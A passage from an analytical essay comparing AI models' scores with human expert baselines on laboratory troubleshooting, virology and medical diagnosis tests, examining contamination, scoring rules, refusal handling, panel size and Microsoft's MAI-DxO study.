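| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep research, without web access | February 2025 | 27% |
| Deep research, with web access | February 2025 | 28% |
| o3 without refusals, with web access | April 2025 | 43%, later lowered |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 43.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 41.4% |
| Median scientist | | 42% |
| Consensus or 80th-percentile scientist | | 54% |

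Web access allows a new kind of contamination, because a model can look up the answers to a published test even if it never trained on them. When OpenAI removed the runs in which deep research had found hints or solutions online, the model's success rate on college-level hacking challenges fell from 57% to 39%. On ProtocolQA, web access changed the score by only one point, so OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect there.

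OpenAI's system card for o3 reports that a version with web access, trained not to refuse requests, was the only model to score above the median scientist. The margin was one percentage point, or about one question out of 108. Three months later, in the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lowered that score after removing more contamination, and every model was again below the median. For GPT-5, OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating and reviewed the flagged runs by hand. The models still scored below both expert baselines.

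GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, is harder to score because it refuses some biology questions. OpenAI's system card gives 41.4% if refusals count as wrong and 45.4% if they count as right. Excluding the refused questions gives about 43%.

With 108 questions, each of these scores has a margin of error of about ±9 points. The confidence intervals in OpenAI's 2025 system cards can be narrower because they include chance variation between a model's attempts but not variation from the choice of questions. Models therefore have no clear lead on this test, in which both they and the scientists have to produce the answers themselves. The best models are about level with the median scientist and probably below the strongest few.

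### Why have the scores stopped rising?

The best score on free-form ProtocolQA was 43% in April 2025 and 43.5% in July 2026. Removing contamination lowered the first figure, so models have made some progress, but very little compared with their large gains on other science tests over the same period. One explanation is that models are poor at diagnosing laboratory failures. Another is that many of the questions don't work without their multiple-choice options.

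A long protocol usually contains several steps that could plausibly cause a given failure. In a multiple-choice test, the test-taker only needs to recognise which of the listed changes would help, but in an open-ended one, someone who suggests a different but reasonable fix may get no credit. More than a third of the questions in GPQA Diamond failed Chandak and colleagues' check for this kind of problem, and OpenAI does not mention removing any such questions from ProtocolQA. OpenAI calls the inserted errors "egregious", yet the median scientist missed 58% of them, which also suggests that something is wrong with the questions.

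If so, the highest score the answer key allows is well below 100%, and may not be far above the models' current scores. Flawed questions lower the scientists' scores too, so they don't explain why models haven't passed the 54%. Perhaps scientists are better at guessing which fault a colleague had in mind when writing the question.

### Published and unpublished protocols compared

OpenAI also has a test called TroubleshootingBench, with 156 free-form questions on protocols that scientists have used in the laboratory but that are not available online. Twelve scientists with PhDs provided its baseline. Together with ProtocolQA, it allows a rough version of the comparison described above:

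| Test-taker | Published protocols | Unpublished protocols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80th-percentile scientist | 54% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, leaving out refusals | 43% | 57% |

For GPT-6 Astra, the formula gives (41.4 − 48.4) − (54 − 36.4), or about −25 points. The result is negative because the model trails strong scientists on the protocols it could have memorised and outscores them on the others. Recall of published protocols should have made it positive. Leaving out the refused questions makes it more negative.

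This is evidence against the view that models succeed at troubleshooting mainly through recall, but it is weaker than 25 points might suggest. The two tests had different panels, and if scores in both were equally spread out, the margin of error is about ±19 points. The questions also differ in ways other than whether the protocols were published. TroubleshootingBench covers specialised procedures in virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, so the scientists may have scored lower because some questions fell outside their fields. Its writers intended the questions for short answers from the start, which avoids the problem with converted ones. And if the 54% is a consensus score, it is a tougher standard than the 36.4%. A proper test would give a single panel both published and unpublished protocols, with the same kind of error in each.

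BioLP-Bench, which also uses published protocols, has 800 questions based on 11 of them. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that all its models from o3-mini onwards had beaten the expert baseline of 38.4%. OpenAI treats the test as contaminated because it is public, although web access again made little difference to scores. Because there are so few protocols, a model that can recall several of them well could gain on hundreds of questions. Models beat experts on this test of published protocols but not on the other, and recall alone doesn't account for both results.

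More tests now use private data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on a test using proprietary laboratory data, a model specialised in biology scored 63.2% and the general model it was based on scored 55.8%. The card gives no scores for scientists, so the results can't show how either model compares with them.

### LABBench2 and the fall in scores

LABBench2 comes from a team mostly at Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI for research. It has more than 1,900 tasks, none of them multiple-choice. Besides new versions of LAB-Bench's categories, it covers patents, clinical trials and judgements about the quality of studies. Laurent and colleagues report that models score 26 to 46 points lower on it than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench.

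It would be easy to read this as the number of points that answer options are worth. Blind guessing can't explain it, since with four options it adds at most 25 points. Elimination could add more than that, and the fall of over 20 points on GPQA Diamond without options suggests that format matters a lot here too. But Chandak and colleagues compared scores on the same questions. Laurent and colleagues changed the questions as well, and they made several of the tasks harder in other ways:

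| Task | LAB-Bench | LABBench2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Figures and tables | The test-taker sees the image | The test-taker may get the whole paper, or have to find it |
| Sequences | The question includes the sequence | The sequence may be in a file or in an outside source |
| Databases | Fewer sources | 43 sources, with more obscure information |
| Protocols | Published protocols | Longer protocols, some of them unpublished |
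| Cloning | Pick an answer about one part of a scenario | Design the whole procedure |

The figure and table questions provide the best evidence about what caused the fall. The team asked each question in three ways: with the image, with the full paper, and with neither, so that the model had to find the paper first. Scores fell at each step, from impressive with the image to much weaker when the model had to find the paper. Removing the answer options can't explain that part of the fall, because all three versions require a free-form answer to the same question. Comparing the old questions with the new ones that include images would show the effect of format, but the team wrote all the new figure and table questions from scratch, so this comparison mixes format with difficulty.

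Models also did very poorly on sequence tasks when they had to retrieve the sequence, while receiving it in a file made little difference for most of them. GPT-5.2 Pro was an exception, scoring low in the file condition because it could not accept the right file types through the interface the team used.

The fall in scores was also partly intended. Laurent (2026), in *LABBench2*, the February post that launched the test, wrote that the team set out to make it harder than the original. Because harder questions can lower scores on their own, the team would have needed to give the same models the original LAB-Bench questions without answer options, and grade the replies by answer matching, to measure the effect of format.

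The new cloning tasks are more realistic. A model has to choose the DNA parts and enzymes and list every step, and a program then simulates the procedure to check whether it would produce the right DNA. Nobody can pass by ruling out wrong options. But there are only 14 tasks, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ±26 points.

### No experts to compare with

Laurent and colleagues report no human baseline for LABBench2 in their main article, so the 26-to-46-point drop in model scores doesn't show that models do worse than biologists again. Experts wrote and reviewed most of the questions, which helps keep the answer key accurate, but checking an answer against its source doesn't measure how well they would do on the test. Experts would lose points too if they had to find the right paper and produce the answer unaided. On free-form ProtocolQA the median scientist scored only 42%,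 so a low score for a model can still be good by human standards.

Human scores would be especially useful for the questions on study quality. Test-takers must explain why a panel of medical experts excluded a particular study from a review of the evidence, and the official answer is the reason the panel gave. A study can have several serious flaws, so a competent reviewer might well name a different one. The team checked by hand that an expert could answer each question, but only a human baseline would show how often experts answer correctly.

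### Which leads hold up

Biologists really did outscore models on figures and protocols in July 2024, but those models are now more than two years old. Of the later results, the models' lead on the original cloning questions is the least reliable, because the people they outscored often gave up. Models have improved enormously and may well be better at these questions than most molecular biologists, but this result is poor evidence of that. Fixing the human baseline would require paying molecular biologists to finish the test, and testing more models or adding more questions wouldn't help.

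ProtocolQA without answer options gives the better comparison, because AI models and scientists answered the same questions and neither could find the answer by elimination. The result is close to a tie between AI and the median scientist, but the questions may not be good enough to show a difference between them.

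## Laboratory troubleshooting tests written to resist recall

A model can sometimes answer a ProtocolQA question by remembering the published protocol. Newer tests try to prevent this by asking about tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up from running experiments and seldom write down. Governments and AI companies use these tests mainly to judge whether a model could help someone misuse biology. The tests are also useful for comparing models with specialists, and the best known has a more careful expert baseline than GPQA, ChemBench or LAB-Bench.

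### Virologists tested on their own specialties

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, released the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. It has 322 questions, which 57 virologists helped develop. Many grew out of niche practical problems the contributors had met in their own experiments, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that argues for restricting access to models with such skills. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. To get any credit, the test-taker has to select every true statement and no false ones.

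The expert baseline comes from 36 virologists. Each answered questions from their own sub-areas, except for any they had helped write or review, and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, a headline gap of about 22 points. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%, o1 89% and o3 95%. That means only about two of the 36 experts did better than o3.

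Models have improved since:

| Test-taker | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Average virologist | 22.1% |
| Virologist at the 78th percentile | 30.8% |
| o1 | 35% |
| o3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as wrong | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, leaving out refusals | about 60% |

The 30.8% and the first Astra score come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last row follows from the card's two scores, 55.8% if refusals count as wrong and 63.1% if they count as right. The difference implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions.

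If the virologists' scores follow a bell curve, their average and 78th percentile imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. The average then has a margin of error of about ±4 points, and we would expect the best of the 36 to score about 46%. So o3 was well ahead of the average virologist and roughly level with the best one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) later placed that model above every human expert on all four of the organisation's knowledge tests, including this one.

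### What the design fixes

On ChemBench, a polymer chemist might have to answer questions about toxicology. The virologists answered questions in their own sub-areas, so a mismatch between their expertise and the questions can explain much less of the gap. Some mismatch remains, because a person can work in a sub-area for years without encountering a particular problem.

The design also avoids the circularity of GPQA Diamond, whose validators helped choose the questions on which they were later scored. Guessing is also unlikely to succeed. Four statements can be ticked in 16 ways, so blind guessing gets about 6% of such questions right, and with ten statements it gets about one in a thousand. Elimination helps less than on an ordinary multiple-choice test because ruling out one statement doesn't make any of the others true.

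The writers also tried to ask questions whose answers nobody could find on the internet. This makes recall less useful but can't rule it out, since a model might have trained on an old thesis or forum post that describes a similar problem.

### Strict scoring and mismatched versions

All-or-nothing scoring makes differences look larger, as it did on ChemBench. Suppose every question has seven statements and a test-taker judges each one independently. The virologists' average of 22.1% then corresponds to judging 81% of the statements correctly, o3's score to 89%, and Astra's 55.8% to 92%. Astra's score is two and a half times the virologists' average, but its lead on each statement is only 11 percentage points. That is still a substantial difference, because the virologists would misjudge 19 statements in 100 and Astra 8.

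The choice of scoring rule has also hidden a difference between models. OpenAI's system card for o3 used an early, easier version of the test, in which the test-taker picks a single correct option. On that version, o3 and o1 both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that when SecureBio later tested them under the strict rule, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

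Comparing scores from different versions of the test can also inflate the models' lead over experts. The virologists scored 22.1% on the strict version, 37 points below o1's 59% on the easier version. When both are scored on the strict version, the gap is 13 points. One chart in the study shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the easier version beside the virologists' strict score, although the caption mentions the difference.

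### Why did the virologists score so low?

Specialists with internet access may have scored only 22% because the questions were bad. Strict scoring could also explain the result, since one wrong judgment fails the whole question, and someone who judges four statements in five correctly will still fail most questions. Test format can greatly affect experts' scores. Experts averaged 79% on multiple-choice ProtocolQA, according to AI Frontiers, while the median scientist in a different panel scored 42% without the answer options.

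Each contributor also based questions on problems that they had struggled with and eventually understood, while the test-takers had to answer without that experience. The 22.1% score therefore doesn't mean that virologists can solve only a fifth of the problems in their own laboratories.

Disagreement between experts could lower the scores further, because troubleshooting often calls for judgement. If a virologist with all the relevant knowledge disagreed with the question-writer about one statement in 20, that virologist would get only 70% of seven-statement questions right. But such disagreement would lower the models' scores too. If it cut everyone's score by the same proportion, a perfect answer key would widen the gap in points.

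Disagreement could explain the models' lead only if models were better than virologists at predicting what a question-writer would think. They might be, because a model is trained on work from across the field and may lean towards the majority view, while a specialist may rely on the habits of one laboratory. The limited evidence suggests they are not. On *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence and worse when the answer depended on what an expert would consider "most likely" or "best". This finding is tentative because it comes from an informal look at the models' failures.

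The effect of time limits is harder to assess, because OpenAI's card doesn't state how long the virologists had, and internet access helps little with only a couple of minutes per question. We can still estimate how many questions they would have had to abandon for rushing to explain the gap. Guessing adds so little to the score that their average is roughly the share of questions they worked on properly multiplied by their accuracy on those. If they could have matched o3 with full effort, they must have given up on about half the questions. For Astra's 55.8%, the share is about 60%. If the questions they abandoned were harder than the rest, these shares would have to be even higher. Some of the virologists may well have hurried, but that alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

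### More informative than older tests, but about what?

Epoch AI reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies in June 2025 and considered the virology test substantially more informative than the alternatives. The virology test is designed to measure practical know-how, whereas LAB-Bench builds on published information about biology in general. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, another common test, resembles a textbook quiz. Epoch AI also criticised ProtocolQA because its errors are artificial and people could look up the correct published protocol in real life.

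According to the same review, a model that does badly on such tests probably can't give much practical help, but a model that does well might or might not be able to. Epoch AI thought that beating experts on the virology test lent "special credibility" to claims about real-world help because the test is so hard and practical, but it remained sceptical of inferring such help from multiple-choice or similar formats. AI Frontiers treats the score as a reasonable proxy for useful ability in virology, mainly because the questions are practical and specific, but it gives no evidence comparing scores with real-world performance.

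In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai described the virology test as limited because it measures only single-turn exchanges. A specialist helping a colleague troubleshoot would normally ask what the controls looked like, or suggest a quick check before settling on a cause. The test doesn't let people or models do this, which may lower the people's scores more if asking good questions is a large part of their skill.

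### TroubleshootingBench and its twelve experts

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, compared earlier with ProtocolQA, goes further to prevent recall by using 52 unpublished protocols. Scientists supplied the protocols, and if they adapted one from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly, so remembering the original is little help in finding the mistake in the question. They wrote three questions about subtle or realistic errors for each protocol, and other experts reviewed them.

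OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) reported that every model scored below 36.4% on the troubleshooting test, the 80th percentile score among 12 experts. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 48.4%, and OpenAI now thinks the test may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it.

Four in five experts fall below the 80th percentile, and AI Frontiers argues that thresholds this high could lead companies to dismiss a model as capable as a real virologist. The 80th percentile is also hard to estimate from 12 people, because it depends almost entirely on the third- and fourth-best scores. If 12 experts are drawn at random, there is a 7% chance that none of them is in the top fifth of the profession (0.8¹² = 0.07).

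For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the standard errors for a panel of n experts are approximately

mean: s / √n  80th percentile: 1.43 × s / √n.

OpenAI gives no standard deviation for this panel. If it is 11 points, as it seems to be for the virologists, the standard error of the 80th percentile is 1.43 × 11 / √12 ≈ 4.5 points. The margin of error is then about ±9 points, so the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 45%.

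Astra's score is uncertain too. Its margin of error would be ±8 points if the 156 questions were unrelated, but each protocol supplies three questions, and a model that misunderstands a protocol may miss all three. A moderate correlation among those three would widen the margin to about ±9. The combined margin for Astra's 12-point lead over the threshold is then about ±13, so Astra may not be better than the 80th-percentile expert. Leaving out the questions Astra refused increases the lead to 21 points, which would be enough to show that Astra is better if those questions were typical of the rest.

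Astra's lead over the average expert is much more certain. Assuming the same spread, the average expert would score about 27%, and Astra scores 21 points higher even when refusals are counted as wrong. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the 12 scores.

### Refusals and a pooled panel

Another of OpenAI's tests shows how much the treatment of refusals can matter. It has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. For a pooled expert baseline, OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question, which gave a score of 80%.

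| How Astra's refusals count | Astra's score | Difference from the pooled experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As wrong answers | 63% | −17 points |
| Left out | 86% | +6 points |
| As right answers | 90% | +10 points |

Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit on what the model might know. This makes sense for a safety decision, but in a comparison with experts it credits the model with 16 answers it never gave. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some reported scores to safety training, which made Astra refuse more often, rather than to greater ability.

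Leaving out the refusals is the best of the three options for comparing knowledge, although the experts' score covers all 60 questions and the refused ones might be unusually hard. The 6-point lead has a margin of error of at least ±10 points, so Astra is about level with the pooled experts. On the virology test, it is far ahead of individual experts. Much of the difference between the two results may come from pooling, though the four-option format probably also helped the experts.

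### The UK institute's comparisons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023, using experts who are independent of the companies that make them. In May 2024, it reported that models answered more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training (AISI, 2024). The experts had web search and up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Three of the five models did about as well as the experts, but all five did worse at writing code for laboratory robots.

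AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October of that year. It uses two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models exceeded the expert baseline by "up to 60%" in relative terms. In biology, that would mean a score of about 61%, or about 23 points above the experts.

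That compares the best model with the average expert. If the scores of AISI's experts varied as much as the virologists' did, a model scoring 61% would still beat about 98% of them. The choice of experts raises more doubt about the comparison. AISI counted PhD holders in relevant topics and "equivalent professionals", such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. People who work in policy may have spent little time in a laboratory, so including even a few could lower the baseline on questions about laboratory techniques.

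AISI also reports that models are up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. If this is a relative figure too, the gap in percentage points depends on the experts' score. If experts scored 25%, the best model would score 47.5% and lead by 22.5 points, while if they scored 50%, it would score 95% and lead by 45. On that reading, the experts can't have scored above about 53%, because the model's score would then exceed 100%.

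Public accounts of these results tend to make broader claims, although the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, limits its claim that models outperform PhD-level researchers to "scientific knowledge tests". Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes models as significantly more helpful than such experts at troubleshooting experiments. Showing that a model helps someone at the bench takes different evidence from showing that it writes good answers. AISI warns that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support PhD researchers give.

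### What STREAM requires of a baseline

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, whose makers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, has three criteria for human baselines. Each has a minimum requirement and further details for full credit:

| | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | How many, their fields, and their education or experience | How the team recruited them, and any likely bias |
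| Scores | Suitable summary figures | Margins of error, the reason for choosing those figures, and differences between the human and AI versions of the test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, the time people actually spent, and any problems during testing |

A developer that gives no human baseline should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. The model report should include all of this, even if someone else tested the experts and published the details.

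OpenAI's card for Astra only partly meets these criteria. For the virology test, it gives the number of experts, their field, their mean score and a percentile. It omits that the experts had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas, which are two of the best reasons to take the comparison seriously. For TroubleshootingBench, it describes the panel as 12 independent experts with PhDs and gives one percentile, but omits the mean score, the time limit, the resources allowed and the payment.

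In the 2025 comparison of model reports, three of STREAM's authors applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found similar gaps. Of the 23 criteria they summarised, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were only partly met. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing fully how the testers drew out the model's best performance, and stating what results would have changed the conclusions.

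Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, but it left out the human scores, which the other two included. When the researchers added expert scores from other publications to Google's six chemistry and biology results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of its three leads comes from the mismatched virology comparison, so that lead is less certain.

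*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covers only three reports, and its authors chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. Applying the criteria also takes judgement. Two authors usually assessed each test separately before all three authors discussed it, and they invited the companies to object.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the arithmetic of all these comparisons, which sometimes reveals a problem, as it did with the relative percentages and the treatment of refusals. They can also compare a developer's score with someone else's. SecureBio ran the virology test on a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8% after leaving out refusals, close to the 60% that OpenAI's figures imply. This is good evidence that OpenAI scored the model properly, but it doesn't test the expert baseline, because OpenAI's threshold still comes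 from the original 36 virologists.

TroubleshootingBench is harder to check because OpenAI assembled the test, ran the expert baseline and tested its own models. AISI has no product to sell, but it withholds the details of high-risk tasks, and its trends report is not meant to compare particular models or developers. Outsiders therefore can't repeat AISI's tests on the same models with the same questions.

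### Which details need to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep much of this material private. A detailed account of which dangerous tasks a model does well could help someone misuse it. If the questions were published, they could enter training data, and tests meant to resist recall would lose much of their value. Developers may also have commercial reasons not to describe exactly how they get the best results from a model.

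STREAM allows developers to withhold sensitive details, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about what it saw. A single example question, with the sensitive parts removed, would reveal very little. Epoch AI accepts that secrecy is partly justified but doubts that sensitivity explains every omission, because companies also leave out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores on a test.

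Details about the experts can almost never be misused. For example, it would be harmless to reveal that a panel had 12 biologists, who were given 20 minutes per question and a bonus for correct answers. There is good reason to keep the questions and answers secret, but little reason to withhold the panel's size, specialties, time, resources and individual scores.

### How much of the lead is left

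The virology test provides the best evidence that models outscore specialists in their own field. Its strict scoring exaggerates the ratio between model and specialist scores but doesn't account for the lead. The leading models used to score about the same as the best virologist and now score clearly higher. TroubleshootingBench, which asks free-form questions about unpublished protocols, also provides evidence that models outscore the average expert, but its panel was smaller and fewer details have been published. The 60-question test shows no clear lead for models over pooled experts.

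All of these tests mark written answers to written questions, so they can't show whether a scientist who followed the advice would get the experiment to work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analyzed participants' transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that models often gave novices incorrect advice.

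## Medical diagnosis: general physicians on specialists' cases

Whereas the virologists answered questions from their own sub-areas, Microsoft's best-known study of medical diagnosis gave general physicians cases that would normally go to specialists. Its system, MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), directs a language model to question a simulated patient, order tests and make a diagnosis. *Science* published the study in October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced it. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalists with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the generalists 47%.

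Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) opened by reporting that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The headline gap on those cases is 47 points, compared with 33 on the emergency cases.

### How a simulated case works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the same project, explains the method. The researchers converted 304 consecutive cases that the journal published between 2017 and 2025 into interactive exercises. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. One patient, for example, is a 29-year-old woman in hospital whose sore throat, with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, has not improved with antibiotics. The test-taker can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the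 Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the test-taker asks for it specifically.

The test has no answer options, so nobody can reach the diagnosis by elimination. It is also stricter than the test in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), which used cases from the same series but gave the model a summary of the whole case and let it list ten possible diagnoses.

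Test-takers often order a test that the real doctors never ran. The Gatekeeper then generates a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But the made-up results always fit the case, while real tests sometimes mislead, so the simulation probably overstates the diagnostic skill of anyone who orders a lot of tests.

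Another model, o3, grades each diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores 4 or 5, meaning that the core disease is right and treatment would be largely unchanged. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with o3 on five of the 112, and in four of those o3 had been too strict. Even if all five disagreements had been about the same side's diagnoses, that side's score would have changed by no more than 9 percentage points.

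### Twenty-one generalists

For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Each worked through about 36 of the 56 most recent cases, spending 11.8 minutes and ordering about seven tests per case. There was no time limit, but the team asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%.

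The team estimated costs by charging $300 for each visit and pricing the tests from a large US health system's 2023 list:

| Test-taker | Correct | Cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI systems were scored on all 304 cases and the physicians on only 56, but this doesn't inflate the AI systems' lead, because they tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Extra tests don't explain the lead either, since the cheaper version of MAI-DxO spent less than the physicians did.

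MAI-DxO has one model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one ranks the likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests. Without the panel, o3 still scored 78.6%, so the panel mostly saves money. Microsoft's comparison of a panel with lone physicians is therefore less unfair than it might seem.

### What the ban on reference materials cost

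The physicians in the preprint could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The team had good reason for this ban, since the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But a doctor with a puzzling patient would normally look things up, and a model has in effect already read the textbooks. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) announced a success rate "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians, who were working under this ban.

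The *Science* version tested physicians with and without references. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives an accuracy of 22% for physicians without references and 36% for those with textbooks and web search.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-DxO, hard cases | 80% to 85.5% | 83% |
| Physicians without references | 20% | 22% |
| Physicians with references | Not tested | 36% |
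| Typical emergency cases | Not tested | 80%, against 47% for physicians |

The ban therefore lowered the physicians' score by about 14 points. Without it, the gap on hard cases shrinks from 61 points to 47, and the system scores a little over twice as high as the physicians instead of nearly four times as high. The 14-point estimate might be too high if some physicians found the published case while searching. But it might understate how much help benefits doctors in practice, because they can also ask colleagues.

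The underlying models changed too, from o3 to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This made surprisingly little difference to the headline score. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report, says that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the hard cases, almost exactly what o3 had scored alone. MAI-DxO added about four points and cut the cost of a case by about $3,000 from roughly $8,400. (The report describes this as the cost of running the AI. In the preprint, the costs are for tests and visits, and running the model costs about 15 cents a case.)

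### One doctor or a whole hospital?

Even with references, the physicians were working outside their field. A family doctor who sees a patient with a possible unusual cancer is expected to recognise that something is wrong and refer the patient to an oncologist, not to identify the cancer. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases, and they ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with hospital-like teams.

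The 36% figure is a reasonable baseline for the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses hard cases better than a general physician working alone. That comparison is useful for a remote clinic without specialists, although the simulation supplies any test the system orders, and such a clinic may also lack scanners and laboratories.

Microsoft's ambitions go well beyond that. Its definition of medical superintelligence, as Сизов reports it, is the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems in medical reasoning and coordination. For that claim, the baseline has to include referral. Let r be the chance that a patient reaches the right specialist, s the specialist's accuracy and g the generalist's accuracy on patients who are never referred. Then

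accuracy of the health system = r × s + (1 − r) × g.

With g at 36%, if 80% of patients reached the right specialist and specialists were right 85% of the time, the system would diagnose about 75% of these patients correctly. If both figures were 90%, it would diagnose about 85%, slightly more than MAI-DxO, and the whole 47-point gap would disappear. These inputs are hypothetical because the study included no specialists or teams, but they are not unrealistically high.

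These cases also say little about the accuracy of health systems, because the journal publishes each case with its final diagnosis, so somebody must eventually have worked out the answer. The health system therefore scores close to 100% on accuracy because of how the cases were selected. An AI system could still beat it by reaching the diagnosis sooner or with fewer tests, and it would be interesting to compare MAI-DxO's costs with what the original hospitals spent.

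### Why the emergency cases matter more

The gap is 14 points smaller on the emergency cases than on the hard cases, mostly because the physicians scored 11 points higher, and partly because MAI-DxO scored 3 points lower. Generalists see patients like those in the emergency cases far more often, so we would expect a smaller gap there if part of the gap on the hard cases comes from testing physicians outside their field.

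Typical cases also make up nearly all of medicine. If one patient in a hundred had a problem as obscure as those in the journal, the average gap across all patients would be about 33 points, almost the same as for typical cases alone. The 33-point gap is therefore much more relevant than the 47-point gap to a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system.

Physicians' expectations may also matter. Doctors learn to suspect common diseases first, a habit that suits a clinic but not a set of cases chosen because they are difficult and instructive. The developers of MAI-DxO, by contrast, refined it on 248 cases from the same series. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (2024) included 80 main patients with only four conditions between them, so the researchers added five patients with other conditions to keep the four participating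 doctors from noticing the pattern. The journal's cases include no comparable additions, such as patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint, so the test can't detect a system that finds a rare disease in everybody.

The 47% is still strangely low, since it implies that physicians with years of experience get more than half of fairly typical cases wrong. According to 박, the cases come from US data on emergency admissions, which would leave out the many patients doctors examine and send home. The official diagnosis may also be more specific than an emergency doctor needs at the time. Both would make the test harder than ordinary practice, for the model as well as the physicians.

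### Had the models read the cases?

The journal's cases are behind a paywall, but models could have trained on them or on discussions of them. If so, a model might recognise a case from its opening sentences alone. A model that otherwise matched the physicians would need to have memorised about 73% of the cases to produce the whole 47-point gap.

Nori and colleagues kept the 56 cases from 2024 and 2025 hidden until they had finished designing the system. Most of these came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have seen the answers to them. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 cases as on the older ones, but with so few new cases, the margin of error on the difference is about ±12 points, and a modest benefit from memorisation could have gone unnoticed. That possibility matters less than usual here because the preprint's physicians were tested on the same 56 cases,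 and the system scored far higher than they did.

That protection weakens with every new model. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after the journal had published all 304 cases, yet on its own it scored 72% on them, lower than either o3 or GPT-5. If models scored well because they had memorised the cases, the newest model should have gained the most. A better test would give a model only the opening sentences of each case, which MAI-DxO has a setting for, and compare its accuracy on old cases with its accuracy on cases published after its training.

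### Validating the test against patient records

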